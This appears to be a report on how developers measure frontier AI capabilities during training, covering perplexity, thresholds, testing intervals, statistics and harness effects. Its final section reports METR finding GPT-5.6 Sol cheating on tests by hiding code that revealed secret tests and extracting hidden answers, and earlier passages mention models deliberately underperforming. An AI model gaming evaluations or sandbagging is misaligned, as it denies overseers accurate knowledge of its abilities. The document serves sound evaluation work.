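OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Models below 0.80 showed sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

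Tracking perplexity during training takes almost no extra compute and works from early in pretraining, even when the model can't follow instructions. The result doesn't depend on a tester's skill at prompting, and refusals can't affect it because the model isn't answering a question. Engineers can also compute perplexity separately for different subjects. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring it on scientific or technical text, so a developer worried about biology could see whether its model was improving unusually fast at predicting biology papers.

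But nobody can predict a particular capability from the curve. OpenAI did not know in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, doesn't know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. That is a good reason to test more broadly as the score falls, though testers still won't know which capabilities to look for.

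Perplexity also leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases capability without improving the score, as Pachocki acknowledges in the list of drawbacks in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own chart, although almost three years separate them, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Someone who watched only perplexity during those years would probably have missed the jump from 27% to 76% on the capture-the-flag exercise.

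In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a change in perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used their perplexity and release date to predict their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52% of the improvement would have continued with perplexity held constant (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models. It might also be too low if perplexity were capped, since developers would then put more effort into everything the cap doesn't cover.

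Comparing models from different companies is harder than tracking one company's models. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average error per token is higher even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use the same test text. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman described as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He suggested that companies report bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the text's length in bytes and so doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Companies would still have to use the same test text, and text that one company has kept out of training may be in another's training data.

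A company facing a limit could also make its score look worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. An auditor who wanted to rely on a reported score would need to run the actual checkpoint on the actual text. For a developer's own monitoring, I would do more testing if perplexity fell unexpectedly, but I would not be reassured if it stayed flat.

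### A trial with 153 novices

High scores on biology benchmarks worry people because they suggest that a model could help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigning 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance. Their main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

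In the group with AI, 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% in the group without it. With about 77 people in each group, that is roughly four successes against five, which is weak evidence that the models were no help. A trial this size could easily miss an important effect. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

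The individual tasks provided more data, because many more people completed at least one. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI reducing novices' chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

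Someone who had looked only at the benchmarks would probably have expected a larger effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that a benchmark score doesn't translate directly into practical help, but only weak evidence that the help was negligible. The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A developer can't wait for a trial like this at every checkpoint, but it can use one occasionally to correct its benchmarks, ideally with more participants or with outcomes that more than one person in fifteen can achieve.

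### The thresholds developers use now

These measurements are meant to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, which developers define in words. OpenAI has two levels for each area it tracks. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that open an unprecedented new route. The definitions date from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but it judged Astra by the existing cyber definition.

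In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel and more destructive ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its entries below follow the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. I have shortened all the definitions, and the last column is my own judgement.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Would two assessors agree? |
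|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Partly: OpenAI defines the novice and the comparison, but not "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full production of a threat without human help | On unaided production, probably; on help to an expert, no |
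| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Only if they first agree on the targets |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | Partly: they can check each attack, but not what counts as "many" or "novel" |
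| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, against a 2024 baseline | No: the comparison is with an imaginary assistant |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | On speed, largely, though only afterwards |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use catastrophic weapons | Partly: the people are clear, "significantly" isn't |
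| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help capable groups to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes | No: there is no past case to compare with |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Only with the same scenarios and risk estimates |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Only with the same risk estimates |
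| Google DeepMind, AI research automation | Fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Largely, given access to the teams' work |

The clearest definition is OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's example is a step like the one between its models o1 and o3, completed in about four weeks. Assessors could check most of this from company records, although they would still have to agree that two models are a generation apart. But the speed-up has to last several months before anyone can confirm it, and by then the developer has had a self-improving model for that long. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, which it defines much less precisely.

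Astra was a test of the cyber definition. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, a statement that *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. By September, the company had the successful attacks on the browser and the operating system. A strict assessor could object that two kinds of target are not "many" critical systems, while a more cautious one could answer that many other systems depend on browsers and operating systems. When OpenAI announced its conclusion, it paraphrased the threshold without the words "of all severity levels", which made the test slightly easier to meet than the one in the policy. I think OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution, but the threshold's wording did not require that conclusion, and a company in a hurry could have used the same wording to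 reach the opposite one.

The biological definitions similarly leave unclear how much help counts as meaningful. If the true effect in the novice trial was a factor of 1.4, one assessor could reasonably call that meaningful help, and another could point out that very few people finished the sequence with or without AI. OpenAI's definition also compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while the trial participants without AI used the internet of 2025. Even a very large trial of that design would therefore not quite measure whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold.

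Developers can keep the broad wording, which protects them if a test turns out to be poor, and add a working definition. For the cyber threshold, the definition could specify which systems to attack, how many successes count as "many", and what help testers may give. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations, so it lacks such a definition. To check its wording before a difficult case arises, a developer can give two groups of assessors the same evidence about several older models, have them decide separately which models crossed the threshold, and rewrite the definition wherever they disagree.

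### When every model passes

Even a well-chosen test can become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to measure the differences between them. If three successive models solve 97, 98 and 98 of the 100 hacking tasks, the third may be far more dangerous than the first even though their scores are almost the same.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched this set of 50 research-level mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The later score comes from a corrected version with 43 problems, which Epoch issued in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. An error in the official answer can make a correct solution count as wrong, so some of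 the apparent progress may come from the corrections.

Faulty problems can't explain most of the increase. Even if Tier 4 had its full share of them and the early model had solved every one without getting credit, the model's true score would still have been under 50%. But a developer watching for a rise of 10 or 15 points couldn't tell whether the model or the test had changed.

The danger that a test is too easy is greatest for the next threshold up. Cyber tests that were hard enough to identify a High model may be too easy to distinguish it from a Critical one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, which showed that it could complete the hardest task but not how far its ability exceeded that level. Testers responded with harder tests, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that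 two models have already solved the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Frontier Model Forum note that developers typically write harder versions when a benchmark stops separating models. If they do so only when they feel like it, they can retire a test just as it starts to give unwelcome results. A replacement rule written before training should require at least the following:

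1. The developer starts building the successor when any model passes a set score, such as 60%, while the old test can still detect improvement.
2. It runs both tests on several of the same checkpoints, including weak ones, so that people can relate the old scores to the new.
3. Specialists set the new threshold score and alarm before they see the newest model's result.
4. Until the successor is ready, a score near the maximum counts as a failure to rule out the next threshold, and the developer moves to a slower and more realistic test.
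5. The developer keeps the old tasks, answers and scoring code, gives every version a number, and rescores earlier models whenever it corrects an error.

Suppose the hypothetical developer writes 60 harder hacking tasks. The checkpoint that solved 54 of the old tasks solves 11 of the new ones, and the checkpoint that solved 38 of the old tasks solves 4. If the old alarm at 50 was in the right place, the new one should be at about 9 or 10. A developer that skipped this comparison and kept the alarm at the same percentage would have set it at 30 out of 60, and the dangerous checkpoint, which solved only 11, would not have triggered it.

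## Deciding when to measure and how much warning to allow

A thorough test of a checkpoint takes days or weeks, so a developer can test only at intervals, and the model keeps improving between tests. The hacking alarm at 50 tasks is useful only if the model can't go from just under 50 to the threshold of 70 before the next test. That depends on what triggers the next test and how fast the model improves.

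### Events that make a test due

| Trigger | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | Steady improvement during pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning, tools and better prompting |
| Elapsed time | Gains from any source, including ones nobody planned | A jump between two dates |
| Training stage, such as the end of pretraining | The large changes that a new kind of training brings | Whatever happens within a long stage |
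| A change in tools or access | A sudden rise in what an unchanged model can do, or in who can use it | Changes in the weights |
| Start of internal deployment | The model's first contact with real systems and many users | Theft, or an accident in training, before that day |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If an improved algorithm lets a developer achieve with one unit of compute what used to take three, a run of two units counts as six. Elapsed time is cruder but much easier to audit, because the auditor only has to check dates. Some developers combine the two. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, according to the policies METR compared.

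A change in tools needs its own trigger for measurement because it can raise a score quickly without any training. OpenAI's policy, in METR's excerpts, covers significant changes to an existing model's deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. The policy also covers agents used only by the company's staff, if they substantially advance the frontier. The European code's trigger points include similar changes.

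Reinforcement learning makes it hard to say when internal deployment begins, because the model is already running code during training. A developer could define it as the first day that anyone outside the training team can use a checkpoint, or that an agent running on it can access the company's real code and systems. Without a definition like this, a company can call months of heavy use "research access" and never trigger the test.

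The right trigger also depends on the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide release, so developers can test for it closer to launch. They need to test much earlier for whether a model can act on its own or deceive its testers. The hypothetical developer might therefore run its hacking tasks at every trigger and its test of how much the model helps novices less often.

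Developers can also use measurements that take little compute to decide when to run more demanding ones. Some watch perplexity and a few benchmarks during training and investigate any sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models. The Forum suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores as well, since the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

### From fixed intervals to judgement

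The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) set a testing schedule that an outsider could follow. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to detect gains from fine-tuning and tools. It thought more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute.

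In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a forum post, objects that an aim is not a commitment.

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that the company applied its rule in practice, testing any model that reached four times the compute of the last one tested, including in mid-training, and retesting its most capable model every three months. By version 2.2 of the policy, which METR excerpts, Anthropic had extended the three months to six. It used calendar time because it had no metric for how much fine-tuning and similar work had improved a model.

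Both companies have since moved away from fixed intervals for testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets dates for publications instead:

- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.
- It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
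- It has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analysed in public.

None of these rules contains a compute multiple, and none applies to a model that is still in training and that nobody has deployed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) now commits the company to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. When a post-training run ends, staff check whether the new checkpoint is materially more capable than the last one they fully assessed. The company also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress is shrinking its safety buffer. The framework does not specify a number of days or a multiple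 of compute.

The compute multiples in the 2023 rules let an auditor work out from the computing logs when a test was due. Under the 2026 rules, the auditor has to argue about whether a checkpoint was "material" or whether the company should have "determined" something sooner. The old multiples did have defects, though, and a company may test far more often than it promises.

### A hundred-day run

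One reason to space measurements by multiples of compute during pretraining is that equal multiples should bring roughly equal improvements in prediction. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's loss falls by a roughly constant proportion each time compute grows by a given multiple. It estimated that a fourfold increase cuts the loss by about 7%.

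Testing at equal multiples of compute leaves longer and longer gaps between tests. Suppose a 100-day run uses compute at a constant rate, with a test at each fourfold increase. If one test falls on day 25, the previous two fell around days 2 and 6, when the model could do very little. The next falls on day 100, when the run is over, so the developer does three-quarters of the training without a test. Testing at each doubling would add a test on day 50, but would still leave half the run uncovered.

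Anthropic's solution in 2023 was to plan for a safety buffer, setting the alarm so that a model just below it would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. In the 100-day run, a model just under the alarm on day 25 would reach the threshold on day 150, so the test on day 100 would come in time. The buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue during testing. Google DeepMind's first version set both the buffer and the interval at sixfold, which left no time for the tests themselves.

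The arithmetic works only if the buffer is sixfold, and nobody can reliably convert a score on hacking tasks into a distance in compute. If the true distance on day 25 was only twofold, the model crosses the threshold on day 50 and the developer finds out on day 100. A three-month limit between tests doesn't help, because the run finishes less than three months after day 25. Requiring a test at least every 14 days would add tests on days 39, 53, 67, 81 and 95. These could be quick automated tests, with a slower one only when a score rises unexpectedly.

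Performance can also improve unevenly within a run. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which tends to bring a late gain in performance. Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance might not scale proportionally with compute in the middle of a run, and planned to fine-tune checkpoints briefly before testing them.

Compute is an even worse guide to when to test during reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 20. Total compute has grown by only 20%, so neither a twofold nor a fourfold trigger would require a test. Yet the imaginary model went from solving 31 hacking tasks to solving 54 in four weeks of reinforcement learning. To reach the fourfold trigger, the developer would have to use 300 units on reinforcement learning, three times as much as on pretraining.

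Adjusting for better methods doesn't solve this. Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through loss on test text, but that loss hardly changes when reasoning improves. The choice of tasks also matters, since a month of practice on hacking exercises will probably improve hacking more than a month on mathematics with the same compute. During reinforcement learning, a developer should therefore test at fixed time intervals, and again whenever it adds a new family of practice tasks close to one of the dangers it tracks.

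### How large the margin must be

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every T months and the developer tests every D months. The measure can then grow by a factor of 2^(D/T) between tests. If T = 4, it can grow by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, with tests every three months, and by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, with tests every six months. The alarm level must be below the threshold by at least the growth factor between tests.

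The developer also needs time to finish the test and tighten security. If this takes R months while training continues, the factor becomes 2^((D+R)/T). The table shows where to set the alarm if R is one month and the threshold is the ability to complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours.

| Test every | Growth between tests | Alarm with no time to respond | Growth with a month to respond | Alarm with a month to respond |
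|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 24 hours | 2.0 | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 14 hours | 3.4 | 12 hours |

The formula fits a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete, but not a percentage, which stops at 100. For a test with a fixed number of tasks, the developer can use the fastest gain it has seen, measured in tasks. The imaginary model gained 16 tasks in a fortnight. A checkpoint that scored 49, just under the alarm, could score 65 at the next test and, at that rate, would be about four days from the threshold of 70. Since the head of safety has two days to decide, the 20-task margin is barely enough.

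The margin depends on the doubling time, T, and estimates of T keep changing. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives METR's figure for software engineering as 4.2 months. A developer that tested every six months would have set a margin of 1.7 using AISI's November estimate and 2.4 using its February one.

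These trends also cover finished models, most of them released. They measure how quickly the best available model improves from one release to the next, while a monitor needs to know how quickly a single model improves during training. That can be much faster, because a training run takes a model from almost no ability to the frontier within months. If the measure doubles every month during part of a run, testing every three months allows eightfold growth between tests.

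Two versions of the same model can differ greatly in capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" version of April 2026. On Epoch's combined index of cyber tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Anyone relying on that trend for warning would have expected such a model in late 2026.

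A developer can get a better estimate of T from its own checkpoints. If one checkpoint can complete five-hour tasks and another, two weeks later, can complete eight-hour tasks, the doubling time is about three weeks. Two checkpoints give only a rough estimate, but if it is close to correct, quarterly testing is far too infrequent. The safest rule is to use the shorter of the published doubling time and the shortest one seen in the developer's own recent runs.

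### What smaller runs can predict

A developer that could predict the next checkpoint's abilities would need less margin. The usual method is to train several small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the full run. This works well for loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code soon after the run began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

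Specific abilities are harder to forecast. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models' results.

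Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If a model's accuracy on each part rises from 80% to 90%, its score rises from about 11% to 35%. A measure that gave partial credit would have shown that the underlying skill improved gradually.

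This is a good reason to record partial progress, but it only partly removes the worry. A break-in that fails at the last step does less damage than one that succeeds, so an all-or-nothing score often reflects the harm more accurately. The developer can use partial credit to anticipate improvement, as long as it bases the threshold on complete success.

Work from 2025 supports both sides. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training and predicted how a run of 100,000 GPU-hours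 (hours of work by one AI chip) would perform. But they predicted scores on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Such a curve can't tell a developer whether practice on ordinary programming will also make the model better at breaking into networks, which the developer needs to know.

Forecasts from 2026 have been weak at predicting what comes next. OpenAI's perplexity curve didn't show which abilities would appear, and AISI's February trend didn't predict the results of the next two models AISI tested. A forecast can still help a developer plan. Anthropic's 2023 policy required one before each training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next danger level, to inform executives and the board. If a checkpoint beats its forecast by a wide margin, the developer should test more often for the rest of the run. A forecast that the model will stay safe isn't a good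 enough reason to skip a test.

### When two checkpoints score differently

Chance affects every score, and long agent tasks give a developer few attempts to average over. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, requires 32 steps, from studying the target to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI reported that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The newer checkpoint also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

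Getting 3 successes in 10 from the older checkpoint and 6 in 10 from the newer one doesn't establish that the newer one is better. The 95% interval, meaning the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with a result, runs from about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. These intervals overlap widely, though overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. In a direct comparison using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, two equally able checkpoints would differ by this much or more about 37% of the time.

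A tester would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit, according to The Decoder. The 84 attempts could therefore use 8.4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $84,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30% versus 40%, would take about 356 attempts with each checkpoint and cost about $712,000.

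Counting completed steps gets more information out of each attempt, because an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 3. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The tester still has to report how much the attempts varied, since one difficult step may have stopped most of them at the same place. Testing on several networks also helps, because 42 attempts on one network mainly show how well the model handles that network.

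The 100 hacking tasks give stronger evidence. If they are a fair sample of similar tasks, the rise from 38 to 54 is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 points. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 54% would score below the alarm threshold of 50 nearly one time in five.

A developer shouldn't wait for proof that a new checkpoint is better before it acts. Six takeovers in ten attempts show that the new model can carry out a takeover, whatever the older one could do. Anthropic's first policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, on the reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. That rule can still miss a capability, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten tries.

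A simple safeguard is to compare the alarm level with the top of the score's interval instead of the score. Suppose the alarm is set at a 50% success rate on the simulated network and the developer runs ten attempts. Two successes would set off the alarm because the interval reaches 56%, but one success would not, because the interval reaches only 45%. A developer that finds this too sensitive can run more attempts to narrow the interval.

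## Making sure tests do not understate the model

More attempts reduce the effect of chance on a score, but the score will still be too low if the test holds the model back. A success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because it might succeed under other conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore describes the company's results as a lower bound, which more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools might raise.

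### Refusals

Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and a test normally counts a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as its warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%.

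Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60 questions. The 90% is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of the 16 refused questions wrong. But it was right on 86% of the questions it did answer, so its true ability is probably above the warning level, even though its raw score was below it.

A more direct solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer trains not to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of Astra for the highest biological threshold, using this version made little difference. The ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45 on a test of predicting which animals' cells certain coronaviruses can enter. On a protein test, the helpful-only version did slightly worse, scoring 0.35 against 0.40. A helpful-only version is trained separately and may lose some ability along with its refusals,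 so a developer should test both versions and keep the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

### Tools and memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. The score reflects how few moves the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which makes the games, published two scores for Astra on the day it was released, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores came from the same model but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each situation, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

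With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning from earlier moves and condensed the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the two best scores used different reasoning effort settings, but effort doesn't explain the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

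OpenAI had found the same problem five weeks earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirmed that the harness has a large effect.

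The Standard harness lets people compare different companies' models on equal terms, which is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep it. But a developer looking for dangerous capabilities needs the higher score. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a safety test without them would measure a weaker system than the one customers already have.

Changing the harness also makes progress hard to measure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. A developer that improves its tools halfway through a training run should therefore rerun an earlier checkpoint with the new tools before relying on the old alarm level, as it would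 with a new set of tasks.

### Time, attempts and training

Models can also do better when they use more computation on each answer. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, which was higher than at low effort. With the better harness, effort made almost no difference, and Astra scored above 96% at every setting. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of effort on one harness and assume it will be the same on another.

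Some attacks take a long time to develop. When OpenAI's security experts tested Astra on a browser, they let it use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the problem) and gave it no ideas of their own. It produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so a test with a 24-hour limit would have missed it. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

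Repeated attempts raise the score too. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

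Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can tell that an attempt has succeeded. A hacker can tell immediately and keep trying, so the nine-out-of-ten figure is the better guide to the danger. Someone following a model's laboratory advice may not discover a mistake for weeks, so the average success rate is closer to what that person would experience.

The last step is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, as someone who stole the weights could. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its openly released gpt-oss model, in tests that METR reviewed. There is little public evidence on how much fine-tuning adds to the newest models' capabilities, so this gain is the hardest to estimate. The made-up developer could measure it by fine-tuning a checkpoint on half of its hacking tasks and testing it on the other half. The resulting weights would be more dangerous than the originals and would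 need at least as much protection.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and got three very different estimates. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of known length, fits a curve showing how success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure doesn't measure how long the model itself keeps working.

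OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's final checkpoint, to a version without refusals, and to the model's raw written reasoning. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

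| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving a long programming problem when it may only have stolen the answer.

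The measurement would have been difficult even if Sol had not cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. As a result, METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours.

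METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This judgement was reasonable but much weaker than an independent measurement. The benchmark scores came from the company under evaluation, and the long-term trend can't be used to detect a model that departs from it.

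A developer with the same problem could close the loopholes, clarify the instructions and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats. The developer should also send the cheating runs to its cyber specialists, because a model that builds an exploit to read a hidden test has shown some hacking skill.

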